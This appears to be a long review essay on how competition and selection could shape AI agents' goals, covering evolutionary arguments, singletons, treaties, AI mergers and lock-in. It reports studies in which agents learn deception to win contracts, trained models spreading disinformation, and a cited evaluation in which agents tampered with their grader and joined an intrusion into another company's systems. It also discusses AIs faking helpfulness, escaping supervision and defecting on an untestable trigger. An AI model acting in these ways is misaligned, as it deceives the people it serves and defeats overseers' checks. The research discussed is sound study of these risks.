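The collapse also depended on customers paying for wrong answers. The average agent at the end of the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens than its counterpart in the token market, but was right 84 percentage points more often. If a market charged agents for tokens and also fined them for mistakes, the accurate agent would be more profitable when the fine exceeded about 337 times the charge per token. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test such a market. They point out that people often don't or can't check the work they pay for, and that most real AI systems face some pressure to use fewer tokens.

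### Selection or a habit of rewriting?

Accuracy might have changed simply because the model tends to rewrite prompts in a certain way. To test this, the researchers ran a neutral condition in which they removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to copy, but an agent's success didn't affect whether it was removed or copied.

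Accuracy rose anyway, from 38 to 67 percent. With only ten runs, the rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.117). Still, it suggests the model may tend to make prompts more elaborate whether or not this helps the agent.

If so, selection explains only part of the gain in the accuracy market, where accuracy rose by 57 points, compared with 29 points without selection. The difference in final accuracy was significant (p = 0.041), but the difference in token use was not, so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to selection and leave the higher token use unexplained. The token market provides much stronger evidence of selection, because accuracy fell to 10 percent there even though rewriting seems, if anything, to raise it. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder, which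 never happened in the neutral runs.

An earlier study by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had no such comparison. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, its agents repeatedly played a game in which they could donate resources to one another. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased among those on GPT-4o, and did not reliably increase among those on Gemini 1.5. Similar competition can apparently push different models in opposite directions. But Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models' habits in writing strategies had caused the changes. The later experiment added the neutral condition to separate the two causes, and hid the rules so agents could not plan around them.

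In both studies, the written instructions or strategies changed, and behaviour changed with them, but the underlying models stayed the same. No agent in the arithmetic market altered its own prompt, so none gave up a goal. The market removed agents with one set of instructions and replaced them with slightly different successors, much as farming spread in LaPolice and colleagues' simulation without any forager deciding to take it up.

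### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent can also adapt by itself, without being replaced. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for contracts in 50 scenarios. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would need 21 days, and a senior developer would charge at least $6,500, so neither can honestly offer what the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders tell it. Another copy of the model checks their statements against the facts.

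After a session of bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. The researchers tried this with six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the ranges across the six when nobody had given them permission to deceive:

| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
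| Turns containing a falsehood | 36–64% | 48–78% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents drift towards deception. The drift is real but fairly small, because the agents were already lying in most sessions. GPT-5's share of contracts won rose from 6 to 48 percent, while its share of sessions with a falsehood rose only from 94 to 98 percent. Better lies and better salesmanship may each explain some of the rise in contracts won. The low initial win rates are also puzzling, because the client was instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner, yet neither the first bidder nor the second won more than 10 percent of the initial contests.

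In a smaller test, the researchers advised three of the models before the rewrite. They told some agents that strict truthfulness was a disadvantage, and others that they should not lie, because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Agents told not to lie could also win, and Gemini won every contract with that advice. But these agents still included falsehoods in about 40 percent of their turns, and Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims a session, compared with about 3.7 for agents without advice.

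Deception did carry over better to new situations. When Ying and colleagues tried strategies from one scenario in nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every contract with the strategies that encouraged deception, while Qwen won 67 percent with the honest ones. They suggest that an honest pitch has to fit the job, whereas the same deceptions work for almost any job. Deception works so well here partly because the client never finds out. The simulation leaves out long-term reputation, as they acknowledge, and clients who returned or talked to each other might reward honesty more.

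They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that a few agents playing differently could not displace. A single rewrite by individual agents can't establish that, because no bidder went bankrupt or left descendants, and nobody tested whether a few honest bidders could spread through a population of liars.

The bidders changed their prompts and tactics, but they were still trying to persuade the client to choose them, as their original instructions told them to. In their written reflections they often chose deception explicitly (Gemini did so in 80 percent of turns without any advice). This is evidence that much of the lying was a deliberately chosen means, which is compatible with keeping the same final goal throughout.

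### Models trained to please an audience

Training alters the model itself, unlike a prompt, which is easy to replace. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the winning one. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

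The table gives results for the second version. The gain is how far above 50 percent the trained model scored against the untrained model, on products, candidates and stories not used in training.

| Model and task | Gain, in points | Type of harmful message | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
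| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the toll in the news story was at least 78. Both models had instructions to remain truthful.

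El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 189 percent rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media. The absolute rates are mostly low, and the link between harmful behaviour and success is inconsistent. Qwen misrepresented products more often but gained almost nothing in sales, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographic facts such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

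The gains seem to carry over to people. In a test with human readers, the trained Llama's product descriptions won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. But real customers may punish false claims more than simulated ones do, because they can draw on outside knowledge or discover that the case isn't silicone.

Training changed a disposition, since the models wrote differently on new material without new instructions. Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to someone imposing a change on an agent's goal. But El and Zou measured what the models wrote, so it remains open whether the models had final goals at all. The models did not choose the change, and nothing in the experiment shows them weighing an old goal against a new one.

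### Do AI systems evolve by natural selection?

Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately created the conditions for selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet these conditions without anyone arranging it. Companies adapt agents to different jobs, developers base new versions on old ones or imitate a competitor's, and customers adopt some agents much more widely than others. He also argues that competition between firms and between armies would lead people to hand more decisions to AI systems and check fewer of them.

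Hendrycks also holds that natural selection tends to produce selfishness. If one company tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent only to avoid getting caught, the second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable illegal things. It will therefore tend to win customers and imitators. Carlsmith sees the same disadvantage in moral limits on means, and here it takes effect through selection among products.

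In this argument, behaviour is "selfish" if it spreads an AI's own information at others' expense, whatever the AI intends. Hendrycks's examples include an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job. This definition would also cover pocket calculators that replaced human clerks. Selection for selfishness in this broad sense is quite likely, but it doesn't imply that AIs will seek power or resist control. The example of the law-breaking agent better supports the conclusion that they will, although it assumes that customers and courts rarely catch such agents.

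Biologists and philosophers have since taken up the dispute. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examined the limits of natural selection as a guide to advanced AI in *The selfish machine?* (2025). Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* (2026) that AI systems might begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. Boudry replied in *Domesticated, not feral* (2026) that evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat. Müller and his colleagues answered that the threat is too serious to judge by intuition.

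Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, cites Boudry and Friederich to argue that nothing in the selection of AI gives it a desire for power. Living things must maintain themselves, and those that failed died out. Evolution made them selfish because they competed for the same food and territory. People instead select technologies for usefulness. A language model does nothing to secure its own electricity, because data centre staff do that. Heylighen therefore expects AI to be submissive and worries more about flattery, citing users who became paranoid or psychotic, or killed themselves, after chatbots encouraged their delusions.

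Usefulness may offer less protection than this suggests. An agent can be useful to one person by harming another, as when it bids deceptively on someone's behalf. People also reward what looks useful, so a client who can't check a claim may reward a false one. Agents can behave badly even without an instinct for survival. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

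Heylighen's argument seems strongest while people decide which systems to copy and pay for. An AI that could earn money and rent its own computers would not have to please users to spread. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long people will keep control of the copying, and what selection would favour if they lost it.

### When selection would favour helping people

Lo and Zhao address this with a mathematical model. Each instance of an AI either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping people and the rest on multiplying, or spends everything on multiplying. Instances with the same policy form a lineage. Helping humanity in general gives a lineage no advantage, because its rivals benefit just as much from a richer human population. Selection favours helpfulness only if the lineage that helps gets a benefit its rivals do not.

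In the model, it can get repairs. With probability *p* in each AI generation, a fault in shared code or hardware hits all of a lineage's instances at once. People then restore a helpful instance with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is above a half. AIs may also be able to restore themselves, and *k* is their capacity to do so divided by people's capacity to restore them. The share of helpful behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

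*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *k*)/(2*s* − 1),

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it is above 1. The first term is the value of helpfulness as insurance. The second reflects the protection that a lineage gets without helping, through people's mistakes or its own repairs.

Suppose faults occur in 2 percent of generations and helping costs 10 percent of an instance's resources. If people never make mistakes and AIs cannot restore themselves, *f* is 0.2. A lineage that never helped would die out at the first fault, and one that always helped would grow more slowly than necessary between faults. Selection stops favouring any helpfulness if people's accuracy drops to about 86 percent or, even with perfect accuracy, if AIs' capacity for self-repair reaches about a fifth of people's.

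People can do better by also rewarding helpful instances in normal times. If the reward is a fraction *B* of an instance's normal output, selection favours complete helpfulness when (2*s* − 1) × *B* is at least *c*. With 90 percent accuracy and the same cost of helping, a reward of 12.5 percent is enough.

These incentives can disappear as both populations change. AIs may need fewer resources to repair themselves than to earn repairs from people. A growing number of AIs may have to share a fixed amount of human help. Checking which AIs deserve help takes effort, but people who don't check may benefit too, so checking can also die out.

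People may not survive even if AIs are somewhat helpful. If AIs can outgrow humanity without human help, the human population eventually declines unless *f* is above a threshold. That threshold is 0.5, well above the 0.2 in the example, when helpful and unhelpful behaviour have equal and opposite effects on people and AI's influence grows without limit. In the model, AIs that cannot recover without people cannot drive humanity to extinction, because their own numbers collapse as the people who repair them decline.

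Lo and Zhao present these results as theoretical conditions because nobody can yet measure most of the quantities involved. The model also describes only what AIs do, not what they want.

Punishment favours helpful AIs only within limits. Suppose people restrict the copying of AIs they judge unhelpful, and 10 percent of their judgements are wrong. Helping reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness by 15 percent, and escaping supervision by 20 percent. Helpful AIs then grow fastest only if the penalty removes between about 12 and 56 percent of the copies of an AI judged unhelpful. AIs that ignore the rules grow faster if the penalty is smaller, while a larger one slows helpful AIs so much through mistaken judgements that those faking helpfulness outgrow them.

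Helpfulness that people have established in this way can also fade quickly once they lose control of the copying. For example, helping might bring no special benefit and reduce the number of copies by 5 percent per AI generation. If 50 AI generations pass in one human generation, a fully helpful lineage would then shrink to about 8 percent of its former size relative to an unhelpful one.

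## World government, treaties and strong defences

Rewards and penalties can make selection favour helpful AIs, but only while someone is strong enough to apply them everywhere. In the 2004 paper that described mindless outsourcing and joyless work, Bostrom argued that only a singleton could prevent such outcomes if competition leads to them by default. Assadi thinks strong coordination among many powers might also prevent them, as might defences so good that nobody needs to coordinate.

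### Why a local policy is not enough

Bostrom contrasts agents that enjoy some activities for their own sake with agents that only maximise their fitness. One way to protect the first kind would be to stop the second from arising. But even perfectly copied minds change as they learn, and preventing that might mean banning experiments and halting social change. People already willing to give up leisure to multiply would also have to disappear, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to achieve this.

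The other way is to change what makes agents fit. Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban, because outsourcing would be very productive for some tasks. In the example of Ada and Ben, when the wage is 120, each of Ada's copies breaks even, while each of Ben's has 20 left over for making more copies. A tax of 10 on each of Ben's copies and a subsidy of 10 for each of Ada's would let both groups grow by 10 percent a month. If the groups are the same size, the tax pays for the subsidy.

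Suppose one city adopts this policy, and a neighbouring city of the same size contains only untaxed copies of Ben. The neighbour grows by 20 percent a month and is almost three times as large as the first city after a year. Selection has stopped inside the first city but now acts between the two. Bostrom expects powers that put enjoyment ahead of productivity to become marginal, die out or abandon the policy. They might abandon it early because they foresee falling behind. A singleton can keep the policy because it has no neighbour to outgrow it.

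People who value joyful minds could also try paying for them in an ordinary market. Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. More productive agents might rob them, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Some joyful agents would probably lose their taste for joy over time, and fewer might change in the other direction. People might also free-ride. If a million people want joyful minds to exist in the distant future, each knows that one contribution will hardly matter and may leave it to the others.

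Joyful agents might survive even a general war over resources. If advanced minds could verifiably commit to a permanent alliance, some joyful agents might join the winning side on good terms and be safe afterwards. But Bostrom points out that a permanent winning alliance would itself be a kind of singleton, and that forming one without the war would use fewer resources.

#### Would it be a tyranny?

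A singleton would not have to control very much. Bostrom thinks it could leave most kinds of agent alone, including many that enjoy nothing, because they may be useful. For example, unconscious robots that owned property could reduce the joyful agents' share of the world's wealth but still make them richer by increasing total production. A singleton could also permit novelty and experiments, since it could step in later if any turned out badly.

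Nothing guarantees that it would be so restrained. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom notes that when an ordinary state stagnates or becomes oppressive, other states may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to better places. These checks would not help under a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that avoiding change might even make it more stable. Bostrom treats whether anyone should promote a singleton now as a separate question.

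While a singleton lasts, no rival on Earth can force it to change its goal, make it hand power to someone more ruthless, or take its resources. It can protect other agents in the same way if it wants to. A singleton also works against agents with locust-like values, because it can tax or ban them without their agreement.

### Three barriers and a lower bound

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition shapes it and almost nobody would have chosen it. Such a future could still be good. The term excludes a compromise that leaves nobody fully satisfied, and a world where firms or politicians compete under rules that someone set up on purpose, because both count as choices.

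Assadi names three possible barriers to an evolutionary future:

- A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let many powers restrain one another by agreement.
- Strong defensive advantage could let each power ignore what the others do.

The chance of an evolutionary future is then at least the chance that all three are absent:

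P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If these chances are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the bound is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18.

These numbers are only an illustration, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. But dismissing the possibility takes a lot of confidence. If the three chances are equal, each has to be about 21 percent or less to bring the bound below 1 percent. The second and third chances are also conditional, which may raise them. For example, powers that distrust each other too much to form a world government may also find it hard to agree on treaties. If that raised the second chance to 0.8, the bound would be 0.24.

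The bound depends on the premise that an evolutionary future is certain if all three barriers are absent. Assadi finds it hard to see how people could avoid one in that case, but two ideas discussed earlier suggest how they might. Competition might favour roughly what people would have chosen, as Millidge hopes. Or Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption might hold, in which case competition would not favour any goal. If such outcomes have a combined 20 percent chance, the bound falls from 0.18 to about 0.14. The calculation also leaves out the chance that humanity dies out, or that uncontrolled AIs seize power, before competition has had time to take effect.

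The true chance could also be higher than the bound, because a barrier can exist and still fail. A world government might choose not to intervene, or it might last a million years and then break up into competing states, leaving most of the future to competition.

#### How likely is a world government?

Human societies have grown from small bands to city-states, empires and a connected world economy, so a world government could be the next step. But Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Existing global institutions mostly have to rely on weak incentives. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks nuclear weapons, but it cannot stop that country by force.

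Conquest might become possible if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of world output to about 15 percent, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to 95 percent. Even then, it might not be able to conquer a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's political influence.

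In 2005, Bostrom thought that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually. His prediction covers more than world government, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Assadi would classify most such alliances as coordination. In the illustration, the chance of either a world government or strong coordination is 64 percent, so the two views are compatible. Bostrom and Assadi also disagree less than they seem to about whether ending competitive pressure requires world control, since a treaty that permanently bound every power could meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

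### Treaties

Coordination without a ruler works on a small scale. Assadi cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's account of fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had been at risk of overfishing. In the 1970s they limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved one spot a day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers watched one another and needed no outside enforcer. States have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

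Rival powers should in principle be able to agree on more than this, because fighting wastes resources that they could share. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two sides with a claim to the same $100. They can divide it peacefully or pay $20 each to fight, with an equal chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B the shares *a* and *b* of what is at stake, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between

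*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

Fearon assumes that the sides can divide whatever they are fighting over, and that they don't enjoy gambling or war for its own sake. If so, there is always some division that both prefer to fighting. The hard part is finding that division and trusting the other side to keep to it.

#### Hidden information

Each side may know things about its own strength that the other does not. If both are certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but each gains from exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other. Telling the truth can also be dangerous. The United States might be unable to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy destroy them.

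Better technology could help with this. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes another possibility, AI agents running on secure hardware that provably deletes what they have learned if negotiations fail. A seller could show such an agent an invention without worrying that the buyer would copy it without buying it.

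A treaty might also cover only things that are easy to observe. *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposed deal in which the United States and China would move all AI chips to data centres that both could inspect. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors could track new ones from the factory. Finding the existing chips would be slightly harder. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were, but they would not need to understand any AI's goals.

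#### Promises that are not worth keeping

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight because neither can trust the other's promises. Fearon shows how this can happen when attacking first gives a large advantage. Suppose two equally strong powers would each lose a tenth of the stakes by fighting, and whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time. Each expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the stakes from a surprise attack. Peace cannot give both of them 60 percent, so at least one will be tempted to attack under any agreement.

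If attackers win only 40 percent of the time, a surprise attack is worth 0.3, so any division that gives each side more than 30 percent is safe without an enforcer. Stronger defences therefore make treaties easier to keep.

A growing rival poses a similar problem. Suppose B would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war against A today, but only a 20 percent chance once A has grown. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10 percent of the stakes by fighting, war now is worth 60 percent of the stakes to B. A could promise B 65 percent for ever, which both would prefer to war. But once A is stronger, it can cut B's share to just over 10 percent, because fighting will then be worth only 10 percent to B. Unless B cares mostly about the near future, it will attack now. As Fearon explains, B's fear of the peace it would later have to accept is enough to make it attack, even if it does not expect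 A to attack.

The music lovers are in B's position if their goal makes them grow more slowly than the reinvestors. They then have a reason to start a war while still strong, even if they are otherwise peaceful. A could remove this reason by giving away some of its new strength, and Fearon notes that states sometimes compensated rivals this way. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that hidden information is often a poor explanation for long wars, which suggests that better inspection alone will not be enough.

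#### Can machines make promises that people can't?

Like the AGI dealing with Alice, states could post bonds. Assadi discusses a proposal for environmental treaties to require bonds, and peace treaties could require them too if someone trustworthy held the money. Assadi also discusses Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement by themselves.

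Rivals would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the robots. In 2015, a programming contest asked entrants to write nuclear inspection software that looked innocent but helped one side cheat. The winning program altered how much of the data the system analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons while keeping the real ones.

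Programs that read each other's code can cooperate without an enforcer. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a result by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and cheats otherwise. Two such programs cooperate even if they meet only once, and neither player gains by submitting something else, because the other program would then cheat. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that this early design is brittle because the code has to match exactly. It also cites experiments in which language-model agents that could read each other's programs were sometimes cooperative and sometimes deceptive.

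Code is less informative if the agents are neural networks. Assadi thinks AIs like today's might understand their own workings little better than people understand their brains, and so doubts that they would coordinate almost perfectly. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that language-model agents could instead make commitments based on shared values, but leaves open how to catch agents that only pretend to have principles.

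AI agents could also write contracts that someone else enforces. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested language-model agents can cooperate this way. The enforcer has to know what the agents agreed and be strong enough to hold them to it. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a discussion of a fictional scenario, a reader describes an AI called Consensus-1 that enforces a treaty and property rights with a robotic police force. An enforcer that could overrule every party to the treaty would effectively control the world.

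Treaties mainly protect resources. They can also remove a reason to hand power to an untrustworthy successor, for instance if two AIs agree that neither will build one. Each party keeps its own goal, though a treaty does little to stop that goal from changing by accident. A treaty that limited growth would deny a locust what it wants most, so the other parties would have to enforce the limit for as long as the locust existed.

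### Merging into one agent

Two AIs that cannot trust each other's promises might combine into one. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trading companies have to bargain, enforce contracts and guess at what the other is hiding. A merger avoids some of these difficulties, but large companies have trouble getting managers and staff to serve the owners' interests. Dai suggested that AIs could avoid this problem too, by jointly building a third AI that pursued a weighted average of their goals, checking it during construction, and then giving it everything they owned. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI than to prove what code an existing one was running.

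Suppose that A wants paperclips, B wants thumbtacks, and the two are equally strong. A war would destroy 20 percent of everything, and the winner would use the rest for its own goal. Each therefore expects

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

from war. If they merge into an agent that devotes half of its resources to each goal, each gets 0.5. They would both prefer any merger that gave A's goal between 40 and 60 percent.

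If A had a 60 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 0.48 to A and 0.32 to B. LessWrong's *Values handshakes* quotes the writer Scott Alexander's suggestion that two such AIs should merge in a 60–40 mix. This would give A 0.6 and B 0.4.

Splitting the universe by treaty would give each side the same share as merging, but Alexander argues that merging has further advantages. The merged AI could use each resource for whichever product it suited best, without trade, and could deal with outsiders as a single agent. Merging also solves the problem of commitment, because no separate party is left to break the agreement.

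#### Merging is a change of goal

A can merge by rewriting itself to want thumbtacks as well, which changes its final goal, or by giving its resources to a new AI, which makes a successor with a partly different goal. The merger passes the earlier test for a worthwhile goal change, because a guaranteed half is better than an expected 0.4. But an agent that could rely on a treaty could get its half without changing its goal, so the case for merging is stronger the less agents can rely on promises.

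The combined goal is tricky to write. If the new AI values a paperclip and a thumbtack the same, and paperclips take slightly fewer resources to make, it will make only paperclips. B would foresee this and refuse. The goal therefore has to guarantee each side its share, for example by fixing how the AI divides its resources.

Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, considers one AI that is satisfied only if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another that needs at least 60 percent to become staples. An even split would satisfy neither, but they could agree to toss a coin and give the winner what it needs. However, a merged AI that adds the two goals together has no reason to toss the coin, because it does at least as well by pursuing whichever goal is easier. The AI with the harder goal would therefore reject the merger. Dai concludes that AIs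 may sometimes be willing to merge only into an agent that is irrational by the usual definition.

Different beliefs can also make AIs unwilling to merge. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe. Each attempt to open it costs $1, which is worth 2 units to them elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3. Each AI is 90 percent sure of a different combination. Separately, each would expect 2.7 units from trying its own. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 percent chance, so it would expect only 1.35 units from trying either one and would try neither. Both AIs would therefore rather stay separate.

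*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a more general result about an agent that serves several people or AIs. If those it serves start with the same beliefs, the agent can give each of their goals a fixed weight. If their beliefs differ, an agent that leaves no room for mutual improvement has to shift weight over time towards whoever predicted its observations better. If Carol and Dan had merged with equal weights before tossing their coin, Carol's goal would have about 89 percent of the weight after 50 heads and 50 tails. Dan would have agreed to this arrangement because he expected to gain from it. So after rivals merge, a kind of selection can continue inside the new agent and reduce the weight of one of the original goals.

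#### Who could merge, and with whom?

Dai thought the agents in any society of AIs might keep merging until only one was left, which would create a singleton without a conquest. Minds that cannot merge might rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking the result. Dai notes that this process could stop when two blocs remained, since there would be no third party left to check them.

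Such mergers might be bad for people. Hanson compared living among far more capable machines to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer, but they can live well in a country that respects their property, and Hanson hoped that machines would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* replies that merged AIs would not need such laws to keep the peace. It also warns that an AI that lets people shut it down or correct it may be unable to merge with one that doesn't. AIs that people can control would then lack an advantage that others had.

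A merger protects each party from losing everything in a war. In exchange, each accepts a limited change to its goal, or a successor that shares part of it. A merger offers less protection against a locust. If the locust counts resources burned in war as consumption, a war that destroys 20 percent of resources is worth 0.5 to the locust and 0.4 to A. The locust would then insist on at least half of the merged goal, and might get up to 60 percent. A would do better than in a war, but the new agent would still burn at least half of everything.

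### When defence is strong enough

Strong defences, the remaining barrier, need no agreement. An agent that can hold what it has can let others grow faster. Assadi gives the example of the Andaman Islanders, who lived far out in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers on the continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the islands, so distance protected the islanders' way of life however productive farming was elsewhere.

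How much protection an agent needs depends on what its rivals want. Suppose the music lovers spend a tenth of their wealth on defence, and an attacker must spend 100 units to overcome each unit of defence. An attack would then cost ten times the music lovers' total wealth. If the reinvestors start out equally rich, and their wealth grows by 3 percent a year while the music lovers' grows by 2 percent, they could afford the attack after about 236 years.

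The reinvestors would still have no good reason to attack, because they would spend ten times the music lovers' wealth to capture at most nine-tenths of it. If the music lovers' spending on defence stays the same, any defensive advantage above 9 to 1 makes an attack unprofitable, however rich the reinvestors become. A rival that wants to eliminate the music lovers, whatever it has to spend, is more dangerous, and only a much larger advantage would keep it out for long.

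Even this danger has a limit if the total supply of resources is fixed. An agent that owns 10 percent of everything faces rivals who together have at most nine times as much. If overcoming its defences takes 100 times its resources, they would fail even by using everything they had. Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing in one can affect another, which may protect an agent even better.

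Strong defences prevent rivals from seizing an agent's resources or using threats of invasion to force it to change its goal. They also reduce the agent's need for a ruthless successor. They work fairly well against locusts, because a locust that wants to grow is worse off after an attack that uses up more resources than it gains. But they don't stop locusts from taking unclaimed resources, and physical barriers don't protect an agent from persuasive messages or bugs in its own software.

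A group whose goal uses up resources may therefore have to follow the patient colonists' plan until it has secured enough territory, and Assadi is unsure whether people would be willing to wait that long. Assadi is also unsure whether future technology will favour defence. If it favours attack, one power with a small lead might conquer the rest and bring about world control by force.

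## Rivals that remain under world control

A ruler that gained world control would still have to keep it. The ruler would depend on soldiers, officials or machines that might develop different goals. Alien civilisations and colonies around other stars could be outside its control. The ruler may also have changed its own goal to win.

### Rivals inside the government

Past governments have rarely kept the same aims for long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) attributes this to foreign interference, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology that favours new values, and rebellion. It cites Caplan's view that succession was the main cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and Sandberg's analysis suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Both could be right, because a regime can outlive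 its founder and still drop the founder's ideas.

A world ruler has no foreign states to worry about. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could deal with the other threats to its goals well enough for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The institution would first have to store its goal. A written constitution leaves gaps, and once the people who wrote it die, nobody can ask them how it applies to technologies they didn't foresee. A ruler could instead store a whole mind that understands the goal and can judge new cases. Error correction would protect this mind from small faults, as it protects the probes' instructions, and copies on several continents would protect it from earthquakes and bombs.

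Keeping the ruler's agents loyal is harder, because they have to learn about the world and learning may change what they want. The institution could often reset them to a thoroughly tested saved state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the situation and compare their verdicts. Researchers need long experience, so they could instead work under copies of themselves that have learned less and must approve every design.

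A vote among copies would cancel out random changes. If five copies each have an independent 1 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that three or more have drifted is about 1 in 100,000. But a vote gives little protection if the same persuasive argument changes every copy. The institution could keep its agents away from such arguments and, if necessary, halt philosophy or even technological progress, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, but the goal would then survive partly because nobody could examine it.

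An agent might also behave well until it sees something its testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. The institution could supervise agents closely whenever such a signal appeared, or try to read their thoughts directly. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure that the institution could keep its agents loyal than that it could store the goal or defend itself.

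A ruler without competitors can check its successors thoroughly because it can accept the slower growth that results. It can also use AIs no smarter than people, which should be easier to understand.

To prevent rebellion, loyal AIs could do every essential job and monitor everyone else. In 2022, renting roughly enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so monitoring one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computing has fallen at least sixfold per decade. If that continued, the monitoring would cost about $400 a year after three decades. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a ruler would need to go this far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a comparably strong institution or escaping into space.

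A ruler that wants to last must also limit its rivals' growth, because even a large lead can disappear. If a rival starts with 0.1 percent of the wealth and grows by 3 percent a year while the ruler grows by 2 percent, the rival catches up after about 700 years.

#### Immortal rulers and designed successors

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes further ways for people to keep power. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

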